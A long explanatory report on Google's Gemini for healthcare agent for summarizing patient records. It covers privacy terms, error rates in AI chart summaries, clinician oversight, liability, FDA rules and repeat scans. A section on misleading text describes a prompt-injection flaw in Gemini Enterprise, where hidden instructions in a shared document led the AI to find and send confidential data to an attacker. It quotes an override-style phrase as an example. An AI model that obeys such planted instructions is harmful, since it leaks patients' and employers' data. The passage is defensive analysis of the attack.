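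Google's general guidance on HIPAA has told cloud customers not to use products in preview with patient data unless the product's terms say otherwise. Gemini for healthcare is in preview, but a record summarizer would be nearly useless without patient data, so Google has presumably made an exception for it. A careful hospital would get that exception in writing before connecting patient records. It would also ask whether its agreement with Google covers the models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and whether those companies receive any of the data or Google runs the models on its own computers.

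Google also says that it never uses customer data to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI products. The promise matters because a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, and because patient records are commercially valuable. Google's standard cloud terms contain a similar restriction, so breaking the promise would probably breach the contract. But a hospital has no practical way to inspect how Google trains its models, so it has to trust Google to comply.

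The wording also leaves unclear whether "customer data" still includes records after Google has removed the details that identify patients. Hospitals should ask, because HIPAA stops applying to data once those details have been properly removed, and a business associate agreement can allow the supplier to remove them.

Aashima Gupta went further in a 2026 interview, saying that Google neither has access to people's personal records nor wants it, according to TechRadar's *Humans will do high-touch, empathetic, clinical judgment-type work*. This cannot be literally true of a cloud product that summarizes charts, because Google's computers have to process the text. She most likely meant that the hospital controls the data and Google does not take it for its own purposes. That claim is more plausible, but what Google's own staff can see is largely a matter between Google and its customers.

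Google Cloud describes its systems as "secure-by-default", and outside audits of the company's security provide some independent support for that claim. Auditors typically check whether a company has security controls and follows them. Their audits would not show whether a particular hospital had connected the agent to the wrong folder.

### When text in a record misleads the agent

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by hiding a command in an email or file for an AI system to read, which security researchers call prompt injection.

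In December 2025 the security company Noma described a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, the workplace product whose customers can now try Gemini for healthcare. An outsider could send an employee a shared document containing hidden instructions. When the employee later ran an ordinary search, the AI could retrieve the document, follow the instructions, look for confidential material and send it to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Google changed the system to block the attack, but the underlying weakness is common to language models, and no company has fully solved it.

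Medical charts contain a lot of text from outside the hospital, including patients' messages, uploaded files, faxes and letters from other clinics. Filtering out suspicious sentences is difficult because an attacker and a pharmacist who has found a mistake might both write "Disregard the previous medication list."

Deliberate attacks through medical records are probably rare, and text written in good faith may mislead an agent more often. A doctor might have written "no further imaging needed" about a sprained ankle, and an inaccurate summary could apply it to the patient's abdomen. The citation helps because a reader who opens the note will see that it refers to the ankle. The best protection against a deliberate attack is to limit what the agent can do after reading harmful text. For example, an agent that can read charts but cannot send messages outside the hospital has far fewer ways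 to leak them.

### Project Nightingale and Google's earlier tools

On 11 November 2019, almost exactly seven years before the launch of Gemini for healthcare, the Wall Street Journal revealed that Ascension, a large Catholic hospital system based in St. Louis, was moving the records of tens of millions of patients to Google's cloud under an arrangement called Project Nightingale. The records included names, birth dates, diagnoses and laboratory results, and the newspaper reported that at least 150 Google employees had access to much of the data. Neither the patients nor their doctors had been told.

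Google and Ascension replied that they had signed a business associate agreement and followed HIPAA. Google said it would not combine the records with data from its consumer products. Legal experts largely agreed that the law allowed such an arrangement, which alarmed many people. The federal health department opened an inquiry within days. No penalty has become public, and the two organizations continued to work together.

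The 2019 dispute best shows what HIPAA does and doesn't guarantee. Under HIPAA, Northwell may likewise use Google's product without asking its patients, and its contract with Google would be the same legal type. Google now emphasizes inherited permissions and the ban on training, which address some of what angered people in 2019, but not the complaint that nobody had told the patients. Northwell could address that complaint itself by explaining to patients in plain language which records the agent reads and why.

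The work with Ascension produced Care Studio, a tool that let clinicians search a patient's records from several systems at once. A doctor could type "blood pressure" and see the readings together. Ascension's doctors tested it, and in 2021 Google extended the trial to more of them in Nashville and Jacksonville. Google broke up its separate health division later that year. In 2022 it agreed with Meditech, which sells health record software, to build the search and summary features into that software. It is less clear what happened to the Ascension trial after that.

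Google then offered similar technology to software developers. Google Cloud (2024) presented Vertex AI Search for Healthcare as a way to search medical records and scanned documents without clicking through hundreds of pages of notes. Clinicians could ask whether a patient had a history of cancer, which can be hard to find because a chart may name a particular tumor without using the word "cancer." A year later, Google Cloud (2025) extended the search to tables, charts and diagrams. It named Meditech as a user, along with Counterpart Health and Suki, which make software for clinicians.

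Gemini for healthcare is at least Google's third attempt to help clinicians find facts in scattered records. The earlier tools mostly responded to questions, whereas the new agent can work through a whole task.

### Epic's own summaries

Northwell may not need an outside company to summarize its charts. In August 2025, Epic announced Art, an AI assistant for clinicians that, among other tasks, summarizes a patient's record before a visit. Epic's great advantage is that doctors already use its software, so the summary can appear beside the chart without a separate connection. Epic can also use AI to draft the visit note inside the record, which Google's agent cannot do.

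For the man with abdominal pain, Epic's summary might well be enough. If the report from NYU Langone has arrived through Care Everywhere, it is already in Northwell's Epic system, and Google's agent has no better access to it than Epic has. Google's product is more useful when the answer depends on information outside Epic, such as an insurer's policy, a clinical guideline or an older record system that Northwell has connected. This makes it at least as suitable for staff who deal with insurers as for emergency doctors.

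Google also competes with other outside companies. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare had gained a link to Epic by September 2026. Northwell could therefore use an OpenAI model either through Google's product or directly from OpenAI.

No public study appears to have compared Google's summaries with Epic's on the same charts. Northwell is well placed to run one because it is a customer of both companies. It could give doctors both summaries of the same patient, unlabeled, and ask them to check each against the full record. If Epic's summaries did as well as Google's on ordinary visits, Northwell could use Google's agent only for work that crosses several systems, and so send patient data to Google less often.

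## Checking the summary for errors

Doctors who compare two summaries of the same chart first have to agree on what counts as an error. Researchers usually count three kinds. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the record supports. An inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the record, such as a dose of 20 milligrams where the chart has 40. An omission is missing information that the reader needed.

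Because Google's agent collects records from several places and cites them, it can also make errors that don't fit those three labels well. The table shows how five errors might look in a summary for the man with abdominal pain.

| Error | Possible example | How a reader might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | A gallstone that appears in none of his scan reports | The citation is missing or leads to a report with no gallstone |
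| Omission | No mention of his CT scan at NYU Langone | Only by reading the chart or asking him |
| Outdated fact given as current | A blood thinner he stopped taking last spring | The date of the cited note, or asking him |
| Another patient's data | A kidney operation he never had | Asking him, or a contradiction elsewhere in the chart |
| Citation that does not support its sentence | "No kidney stones", linked to a note about his ankle | Opening the link |

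Checking citations can miss an outdated fact because the fact was once true and the citation leads to a real note about the right patient. The same check can miss another patient's data if faulty patient matching has already put it in the chart. The agent could also open the wrong record itself. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that an early mistake about identity can affect everything an agent does afterwards while the final answer still looks correct. A hospital therefore needs to check which records the agent opened as well as what it wrote.

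### Why omissions are hardest to catch

A nurse can check a sentence in the summary by opening its source, but she can't find omissions that way. Finding them takes most of the work the summary was supposed to save. She has to go through the chart, decide which facts matter and then look for each one in the summary, as Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmitEHR*.

Clinicians also disagree about which facts matter. In *CARE* (2026), two clinicians marked omissions in summaries of hospital stays, and the overlap between their marks scored 0.85, where 1 is complete agreement. The score was 0.72 for notes of doctor-patient conversations.

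AI checkers, like the nurse, can miss what a summary leaves out. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) used one to check 52 summaries of mental health records, and the checker found only five distorted claims. A separate measure showed that about half of the medical concepts in the original records were missing from the summaries. Many of these omissions were probably reasonable, since a summary has to be shorter than its source. But the checker scored only the claims that the summaries made, so it could not distinguish reasonable omissions from dangerous ones.

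### The missing allergy entry at HCA

In 2024, HCA Healthcare was testing a tool built with Google's AI that writes the report one nurse gives the next at the end of a shift. Nini Loomis, a nurse with almost two decades of experience at one of its Florida hospitals, noticed that the report on one of her patients left out whether the patient had any drug allergies. She said it should have read "no known drug allergies", according to Bloomberg's *Google Taps AI to Revamp Costly Health-Care Push Marred by Flops* (2024).

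This patient apparently had no known allergies, and Bloomberg reported no harm. The omission was still dangerous, because a nurse who sees no mention of allergies cannot tell whether the patient has none, nobody asked, or the tool left out a penicillin allergy.

An emergency doctor at an HCA hospital in Florida found a similar gap in a Google-powered app that writes up visits. For a patient with back and leg pain, the app left out that her leg strength was normal and that her neck and middle back were not tender. Software may drop normal findings like these because they look unimportant, but doctors use them to rule out serious causes. A hospital can require an allergy entry on every report, but it can't require one for every earlier scan or normal finding that might matter.

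HCA was using the handoff tool with real patients at four hospitals, and 89% of the nurses testing it called it somewhat or very helpful. This doesn't contradict what Loomis found, because a tool that helps on most shifts can still leave out an allergy on one. HCA told Bloomberg that doctors and nurses would remain responsible for checking the output, and that their corrections were improving the technology each week.

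It gave no error rate, and none seems to have appeared since. HCA still works with Google and is a launch partner for the new product, according to Newsroom America's *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare to Cut Administrative Burden* (2026). Diaz's *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (2026) names HCA among the health systems whose workers help shape AI tools.

### Error rates in real patient records

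No error rates for Gemini for healthcare are public. The closest evidence comes from other tools, some of which used models that are now very old.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed each summary independently, and a senior doctor settled any disagreements. The reviewers found that 47% of the summaries omitted something relevant, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% contained an inaccuracy. Each summary covered a single note of about 800 words, which is a far easier task than condensing years of records.

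The measured hallucination rate overstates what a working hospital would see, because the most common type arose when GPT-4 filled in words that the university had removed from the notes to protect privacy, and a live chart has no such blanks. Most of the errors were minor, but one summary listed a likely stroke as the diagnosis for a patient who had a migraine.

Epic's early summary tool produced a similar pattern. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten doctors in San Diego on 147 summaries. The doctors mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. In one case, a cardiologist had called the narrowing of a heart valve severe, but the summary described it as moderate. The tool also used GPT-4 from 2023, and could handle so little text at once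 that it sometimes read only two notes. The counts include only what doctors noticed and wrote down, so they probably understate errors, especially omissions.

Two studies used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer Google model that is still well behind the current one. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the first, in which Stanford doctors received AI drafts of discharge summaries for patients in a 24-bed hospital unit over ten weeks in 2025. The doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm.

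One doctor thought a draft could cause moderate harm. It mentioned a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had finished the treatment and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided the draft posed no risk.

Lin and colleagues searched much harder for omissions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital stays, then used a separate model, trained on clinician-written summaries, to pick out important sentences missing from Gemini's version. Two clinicians each reviewed the ten strongest candidates for every stay. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both agreed that at least one particular candidate was an important omission.

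The 25% and 96% figures come from the same AI model, and the way people searched for errors probably accounts for much of the difference, though the surrounding software and the patients also differed. Busy doctors reported what they noticed, whereas the two clinicians had a list of suspected omissions, each with a short AI-written explanation. The list included no harmless gaps as decoys, so nobody knows how often the clinicians would have agreed that one was an omission. The 25% figure is probably too low, and the 96% figure may be too high.

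The best comparison for summaries of records from several institutions is ChatEHR, Stanford's own tool for asking questions about a patient's chart. More than half of its sessions draw on records from outside organizations. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) used an AI checker on 719 summaries from late 2025 and estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies in each. Half of the summaries had at most one such error. In an earlier batch, most errors were about the order of events, numbers such as lab values, or who had done what. The checker did not count omissions.

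Outside records can also make a summary more valuable. One ChatEHR user described a biopsy that specialists could not classify after almost 70 laboratory stains. The tool found a diagnosis from another institution, which led them to a definite answer.

A study at Duke University's health system suggests the Stanford averages may be too high. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues used a similar AI checker on their own chart tool, then verified its work by hand for five patients. The checker flagged 17 of 187 claims as unsupported, but 11 of the 17 were supported. Two of the other six were true but lacked a proper citation, and the real errors included outdated information. If Stanford's checker raised false alarms at the same rate, the average of 2.33 errors per summary would fall to about 0.8, but five patients are too few to rely on that correction.

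The Duke trial also compared the tool with people working without it, which most error studies do not do. Twenty clinicians and other staff each completed five cases with Scout and five using only the record software. They were told to verify their work, and they took about 6 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it. Senior doctors who did not know which method produced each answer rated the two about equally accurate and the Scout answers somewhat more complete. People also leave things out when they search a long chart by hand, so a tool with a worrying omission rate could still be an improvement.

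Hospitals have started using AI summaries without waiting for better data on errors. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey rolled out Gemini summaries in June 2025, and clinicians had generated more than 17,000 by October, according to Google Cloud's *Hackensack Meridian Health Transforms Patient Care with AI Agents* (2025). The announcement contains no error rate. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomized trial of Epic's summaries with 284 doctors, but the trial is mainly about doctors' mental workload.

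### Whether clinicians notice mistakes

Citations protect patients only if somebody opens them, and there appears to be no published count of how often clinicians do. There is reason to think they often don't. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, two of whom work for a company that sells summaries, say that links to whole documents are of limited use to clinicians who are short of time. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy, printing the exact supporting quotation beside each claim. Most of the models they tried could do this for over 90% of claims, but the models were answering general medical questions, not summarizing charts.

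NYU Langone found signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and overlook its mistakes, among doctors using AI drafts of discharge summaries. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts, yet senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies when reviewing them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The hospital then added links from each fact to its source.

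Experiments with planted errors support the same conclusion, though none used chart summaries. In a trial reported by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Most primary care doctors in a study covered by Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* missed significant errors in AI-drafted messages to patients.

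The largest effect comes from a mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In it, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Rating an image is also a different task from checking a sentence against a note.

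Better software may make people check less. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI tools that write up consultations, reports this warning from a workshop held by the British medicines regulator. Suppose a nurse reads 20 summaries a day and one in 1,000 contains a serious error. She would see one about every 50 working days, and few people stay alert for that long. The audit recommends closely reading certain parts of a note before signing it, including allergies, medicines, and any test or prescription recorded as done when the doctor only proposed it.

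### A test before wide use

Northwell has not said how it will test the agent's summaries. A reasonable procedure, drawing on the methods of these studies, would be:

1. Draw one random sample from the patients whose charts staff will summarize, and a second sample of difficult charts. The difficult ones should include long illnesses, documents from several hospitals, conflicting medicine lists, diagnoses that a later doctor ruled out, and patients who share a name and birth date.
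2. Before anyone sees the summary, have a clinician read the chart and list the facts that it must contain. This is slow, since the hospital stays that Lin and colleagues studied averaged about 580 sentences each, but it is the most direct way to count omissions.
3. Have two clinicians compare each summary with the chart and the list, without seeing each other's marks. They should open every citation and confirm that the agent used only this patient's records. A third clinician settles disagreements.
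4. Grade each error by the harm it could do. Williams and colleagues used a scale from 0, for no potential harm, to 7, for potential death. A hospital should decide in advance which grades count as serious.
5. Mix in unlabeled summaries that clinicians wrote, so that the hospital can compare the agent with its present practice. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) made this comparison for 100 hospital stays.
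6. Keep the marked charts and repeat the test whenever the AI model changes. Stanford does this for the fixed tasks it has automated. Northwell should also repeat it after a change to a skill or connector.

AI checkers can reduce the work of repeat checks. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* found that a panel of AI models could reliably reproduce doctors' fact-checking. But Duke encountered false alarms, so clinicians should still review what a checker flags, along with a sample of what it passes.

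### What 300 clean summaries prove

If the clinicians review 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%, or 100 in every 10,000 summaries. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance that all 300 were clean would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the review therefore rules out rates above about 1% but not lower ones.

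A shortcut gives nearly the same answer: divide three by the number of clean summaries.

| Summaries reviewed, with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Serious errors per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than these limits. But HCA's hospitals have more than 60,000 nurse handoffs a day. If nurses used the tool for every handoff, a serious error in one of every 1,000 reports would mean more than 60 serious errors a day.

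The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, a serious error rate of 2% is still plausible even when 300 summaries appear clean. The calculation applies only to the random sample. The difficult charts are included to show how the tool fails, and their error rate would not apply to ordinary patients.

Few hospitals will have two clinicians read 3,000 charts, so some testing has to continue after launch, with a small group of users and regular spot checks. User complaints are a poor substitute because only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, and Duke's users rated about 4% of their interactions with Scout.

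### Who answers for a mistake

Kahl and colleagues write that the doctor must verify the summary and would be liable for acting on wrong information in it. HCA likewise made its doctors responsible for checking AI-generated notes. This fits American malpractice law, which usually judges clinicians by the care a reasonable colleague would have taken. A doctor who prescribes penicillin because a summary left out an allergy will have trouble defending the decision if the allergy was plainly visible in Epic.

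The hospital can also be liable. It is generally responsible for its employees' negligence, and a patient could argue that it chose the tool carelessly or failed to test it. A patient might also sue the software company, but would have to show that a defect caused the harm. The company would reply that it had told clinicians to check the summaries. The contract between the hospital and the supplier may determine which of them pays. Courts have had little opportunity to rule on AI chart summaries.

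It is reasonable to make doctors responsible for catching an invented finding when there is a link beside it to check. It is harder to justify making them responsible for omissions, which they can rule out only by reading the whole chart. A hospital contradicts itself if it buys a summarizer to save doctors that reading and then blames them for not doing it.

### How the FDA treats this kind of software

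The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about patients or with sources such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision about care. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA revised its guidance on how it interprets these conditions in January 2026.

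A summary of written records with a link for every finding seems to fit the FDA's criteria for non-device software fairly well, especially if it makes no recommendation, but an agent that examined the CT images would not. Urgent decisions are a harder case, because the FDA has held that clinicians can't independently review the basis for the software's output if they have no time to do so. A doctor using a summary for next week's stomach appointment has time to open the links, while D'Angelo's emergency doctor may have very little. Advice from the agent against repeating a scan would also be more likely to count as a device function than a plain list of earlier scans.

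The exemption depends on what the software is designed to let clinicians do, and it does not require evidence that they open the links. The FDA does not review the error rates of exempt software before a hospital uses it, so the hospital's own test may be the only one done on its patients' records.

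## Using earlier results to avoid a repeat scan

Patients like D'Angelo's, with four earlier CT scans, must turn up in real emergency rooms, and an agent that found the earlier scans could sometimes prevent another. How many scans it would prevent depends on how common such repeats are, how many have some other cause, and whether doctors cancel the order once they see the earlier result. Most of the research on these questions is American and uses data from 2018 or earlier. Some of it supports D'Angelo, but the largest studies found little or no benefit from sharing records.

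### How often patients have repeat scans

Researchers usually count a scan as a repeat if the patient had the same type of scan on the same body part within the previous 30 or 90 days. The hospital or insurance data they use seldom show why the doctor ordered the second scan, so the counts include scans that patients needed.

*Does Health Information Exchange Reduce Redundant Imaging?* (Lammers and colleagues) followed patients who went to more than one unaffiliated emergency department in California or Florida. *Health Information Exchange and the Frequency of Repeat Medical Imaging* (Vest, Kaushal and colleagues, 2014) used claims from two insurers around Rochester, in western New York. Two other studies used national data from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. *Electronic connectivity between hospital pairs* (Adler-Milstein, Linden and colleagues,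 2023) looked at people who returned to an emergency department within a month, and *Impact of Electronic Information Exchange on Repeat Imaging During 30-Day Readmissions* (Turbow and colleagues, 2024) looked at people who were readmitted to hospital. NEJM Clinician summarized a smaller study of injured patients transferred from other hospitals to a trauma center in Vermont.

| Study | What counted as a repeat | How often it happened |
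|---|---|---|
| Vest and colleagues, 2009–10 | Same type of scan, same body region, within 90 days | After 3.8% of CT scans and 7.7% of all imaging |
| Lammers and colleagues, 2007–10 | Same type of scan, same body region, at an unaffiliated emergency department within 30 days | 14.7% of patients with a CT at the first visit |
| Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2018 | CT or MRI of the same body region at a second emergency visit within 30 days | 26% at the same hospital, 29% to 32% at a different one |
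| Turbow and colleagues, 2018 | Any imaging of the same body system during a readmission within 30 days | 14.3% |
| Vermont trauma transfers | CT of the same body part within 24 hours | 28% of patients |

The rates vary so much mainly because the studies start with different patients. Vest and colleagues started with every CT scan, and most of those patients did not need another within three months. Adler-Milstein and colleagues counted only older people who had returned to an emergency room, many of whom were presumably still ill. The share of a hospital's CT orders that are repeats is probably closer to the Rochester figure. It may be higher in emergency rooms, since some patients go from one to another with the same pain.

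None of these rates measures how many patients have had four earlier scans. Few studies assess whether the second scan was necessary. Bloomrosen and Feldman (2025), in *Health Information Exchange*, describe a Dutch study that did, mostly of cancer patients whose doctors had referred them to another hospital. Its researchers judged that 15.8% of the sample had unnecessary repeat tests.

### Why doctors scan again

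Trauma centers have studied why CT scans are repeated. In Vermont, 38 of 137 patients had a duplicate CT, 16 because their condition had changed and 14 because the earlier data had not come through properly. At a Swiss trauma center, the main reason was problems with transferring images, according to *Key reasons for repeated CT in trauma transfers*. The Radiological Society of North America's *System inefficiencies lead to duplicate CT studies* lists other reasons, including poor image quality and the need to follow up an injury seen on the first scan.

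Other American trauma centers have rescanned more than half of the patients they received from other hospitals. One repeated head scans mostly for medical reasons, but repeated scans of other body parts mainly because the first hospital's technique was inadequate.

The doctors in these studies nearly always knew about the first scan, because another hospital had just sent them the patient. The studies are therefore good evidence about missing images, but not about the problem D'Angelo describes, in which the doctor doesn't know that a scan exists.

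Turbow and colleagues suggest reasons that apply more widely. Ordering a new test may be easier than searching an exchange for an old one. The exchange may not have what the doctor wants, or the doctor may not trust another hospital's reading. Many doctors also fear missing a diagnosis, a concern that insurance claims do not record.

| Reason for scanning again | Could a better summary remove it? |
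|---|---|
| The doctor does not know about the earlier scan | Yes, if the report has reached the hospital |
| The doctor suspects an earlier scan but has no time to look for it | Yes |
| The report has arrived but the images have not | Only if the report answers the doctor's question |
| The earlier images are poor or the technique was wrong | No |
| The patient's condition has changed, or a follow-up scan is due | No |
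| The doctor doubts the earlier reading or fears missing something | Sometimes, if the report is recent and detailed |

Doctors plan some repeat scans from the start. For example, DiFabio describes a 2025 review of the best time to repeat a head CT after a brain injury. An agent that treated every repeat scan as waste would be wrong about these patients.

### Studies that found fewer repeats

Lammers and colleagues compared 37 emergency departments that joined a record exchange with 410 that did not. Joining was associated with a fall of 8.7 percentage points in repeat CT scans, more than half the average rate. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 14.7 points. A fall at the upper end would mean that repeat CT scans had almost stopped.

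The researchers knew whether a department had joined an exchange, but not whether the patient's other hospital belonged to the same one or whether a doctor had opened any of the shared records. The effect is surprisingly large, given that many of the earlier records must have been inaccessible. Hospitals that joined early may also have been improving in other ways.

Even if the effect was real, the savings would be tiny by the standards of American healthcare. Lammers and colleagues estimated that the country would avoid $19 million a year in scans, at Medicare's 2012 prices, if every emergency department took part. The estimate is low partly because they counted only patients who went to unaffiliated emergency departments within 30 days.

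The Rochester exchange logged every time someone opened a patient's record, so Vest and colleagues could check whether repeat scans were less common when someone had done so. Someone opened the record after 11.8% of scans. Of those scans, 5.2% were repeated, compared with 8.0% of the rest. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the odds of a repeat were 25% lower when someone had opened the record. The benefit appeared for ultrasounds and x-rays but not for CT, although there were only about 350 repeat CT scans.

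The researchers' counting method probably exaggerates the benefit. They classed a record as opened only if someone opened it before the repeat scan or, if there was no repeat, within 90 days. Doctors therefore had only five days to open the record of a patient who had another scan on day five, but 90 days if the patient had no repeat. This would make opening records appear to reduce repeat scans even if nobody acted on what was in them. But doctors opened records more often for sicker patients, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

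The paper also estimates that opening the record would prevent one repeat for every 36 scans. That matches the unadjusted difference of 2.8 percentage points, but the adjusted odds imply about one repeat prevented for every 54 scans.

The lack of an effect on CT matters because CT scans are expensive. HMP Global Learning Network's *Health information exchange reduces unnecessary imaging lowers costs* reports a related study in which advanced scans such as CT and MRI accounted for 12.8% of the tests avoided but half of the estimated savings.

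*The benefits of health information exchange* (Menachemi, Rahurkar and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 24 articles on record exchange. Seven used methods suited to showing cause and effect, and all seven reported some benefit. That standard is fairly easy to meet, because many articles tested several outcomes and an improvement in any one of them counted. About 40% of the analyses came from a handful of exchanges in New York State, which makes the review more relevant to Northwell. But the review found benefits less often for exchanges run by software suppliers, and Northwell will rely heavily on Epic's.

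Three of the same researchers had published a less encouraging review in 2015. According to The Incidental Economist's *Not enough known about health information exchanges*, 17.7% of the analyses from randomized trials found a benefit, compared with 66.2% of those from other types of studies.

The study closest to what Google's agent would do looked at a viewer that lets doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs see a patient's military, veterans' and some outside records together. Like the agent, the viewer can read records but not change them. Yuan, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Health Record Viewers and Reduction in Duplicate Medical Imaging*, examined 892 primary care visits by people who had recently left the military and had a scan there within the previous 90 days. Clinicians who had used the viewer at least once in the past six months ordered a duplicate scan at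 6.1% of visits, compared with 11.2% for those who had not.

That is a large difference, but it rests on only 70 duplicate scans, and the patients' average age was 34. In a more direct comparison, the duplicate rate was nearly the same, at 7.9% for visits where the clinician opened the viewer for that patient and 7.8% for visits where the clinician did not. Yuan and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading because clinicians tend to open the viewer for complicated patients. They may be right, but clinicians who use such a viewer may also be more careful about ordering scans, in ways that the researchers' adjustment for past ordering doesn't capture.

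### National studies that found no reduction

Adler-Milstein and colleagues improved on much of the earlier work by checking whether each pair of hospitals belonged to the same exchange. They analyzed about 58,000 pairs of emergency visits. After adjustment, patients had a repeat scan in 31.9% of cases when the two hospitals weren't connected and 29.6% when they were, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One alternative analysis found a significant reduction of 3.8 percentage points, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

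Patients who returned to the same hospital are the most informative comparison for Northwell. The earlier scan was in that hospital's own files, yet 25.6% of these patients had another scan of the same body region within 30 days. If outside records became as useful as a hospital's own, repeats might fall from 31.9% to 25.6%, a drop of only about a fifth.

This is only a rough guide to what an agent could achieve. People who return to the same hospital may differ from those who go elsewhere, and their doctors may already know them. But busy doctors may overlook scans in their own hospital's records, and an agent that pointed those out could prevent more than a fifth of repeats.

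Turbow and colleagues studied 275,860 pairs of hospital stays and found no reduction either. Patients without Alzheimer's disease had 5% higher odds of repeat imaging if their second stay was at a different hospital, and a shared exchange did not remove the difference. The study used a loose definition of a repeat, which counted a chest CT after a chest x-ray even if the doctor ordered the CT because of something on the x-ray. The paper also cites a 2012 study in which doctors with access to earlier images had 40% to 70% higher odds of ordering more.

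Both Medicare studies used data from 2018 and recorded whether hospitals were connected, not whether doctors looked at the records. Doctors often don't look at them. *Patterns and predictors of clinician use of interoperability tools* (Ashtari, Holmgren and Rodriguez, 2026) measured how often clinicians at a San Francisco health system opened outside records in Epic. The share of visits in which they did ranged from 13% in dermatology to 56% in kidney medicine. Use rose by 43% between 2018–19 and 2020–21, so doctors today may look more often than those in the Medicare studies. The data did not cover emergency rooms.

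California Health Care Foundation's *Health data exchange drives efficiency cuts costs* (2025) reports a larger reduction, of 9% to 25%, for CT scans, x-rays and ultrasounds in emergency departments with access to an exchange. But Adler-Milstein told the foundation that most of the savings from sharing records are in "administrative waste", such as faxing and tracking down charts. That supports D'Angelo's complaint about time at the computer more than his complaint about CT scans.

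### How an AI summary might differ

These studies all test record sharing or record viewers, not AI summaries. The Duke and UCLA trials involve AI summaries, but they don't show whether patients had fewer scans.

A summary could plausibly do better. In Rochester, nobody opened the exchange after nearly nine in ten scans, so the records could not have changed most decisions. An agent that showed the doctor the earlier result every time could inform many more of them. The best evidence against expecting too much comes from the same-hospital patients, whose doctors had the easiest access to earlier results and still ordered many repeats.

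*Influence of Previous Emergency Department Visit Information on Care of Current Patients* (Noriega, Nañez and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors would use records from a patient's earlier visit. Twenty-two emergency medicine residents in El Paso, Texas, reviewed the charts of 55 patients who had visited another hospital's emergency room within the previous three days. Two residents reviewed each patient, first reading the current chart and then taking four minutes with the earlier record. In 56% of cases, both residents agreed that the earlier record would change whether they requested more imaging.

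An earlier record can lead a doctor to order a scan as well as to skip one, so the 56% figure is not an estimate of cancelled scans. The residents were also reading about patients someone else had already treated, so no patient was waiting and they did not risk being blamed for a mistake.

Getting records sooner may also help. *The Effects of Health Information Technology on Quality of Care* describes a study by Everson and colleagues of 2,163 emergency patients whose doctors had used outside information. Getting that information an hour sooner was associated with a 2.5% lower likelihood of a CT scan and a stay about 53 minutes shorter. This may be partly because record requests and discharges both move faster on quiet shifts.

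### What has to happen before the doctor signs the order

Suppose the man with recurring abdominal pain returns to a Northwell emergency room, and the report of his CT at NYU Langone arrives soon after he registers. Staff in many emergency rooms order tests early to save time, so they may order a new CT before the treating doctor has read the report. A summary that appears half an hour later may come after the scan.

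Somebody also has to ask the agent for the summary, and the doctor in D'Angelo's example has little reason to ask because the doctor doesn't suspect there were earlier scans. Northwell would do better to have the agent prepare a summary for every patient at registration, or to show earlier scans on the screen where doctors order new ones. The agent cannot write to Epic, so a warning on that screen would probably have to come from Epic or from software that Northwell adds.

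The warning would need to be selective, since doctors who see too many irrelevant alerts start to ignore them. A scan from three weeks ago for the same pain is worth showing. The doctor may not need a new one if the report was normal and the man's symptoms are the same. If he now has a fever, the old scan won't be enough, because appendicitis can develop within a day. An earlier scan for kidney stones may also have been done without contrast dye, which would make it less useful for finding other problems.

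The doctor then has to trust the earlier result. A link to the full report helps, and the images help more. Even so, few doctors get into trouble for ordering an unnecessary scan, while a doctor who relies on another hospital's scan and misses appendicitis may have to defend that choice in court.

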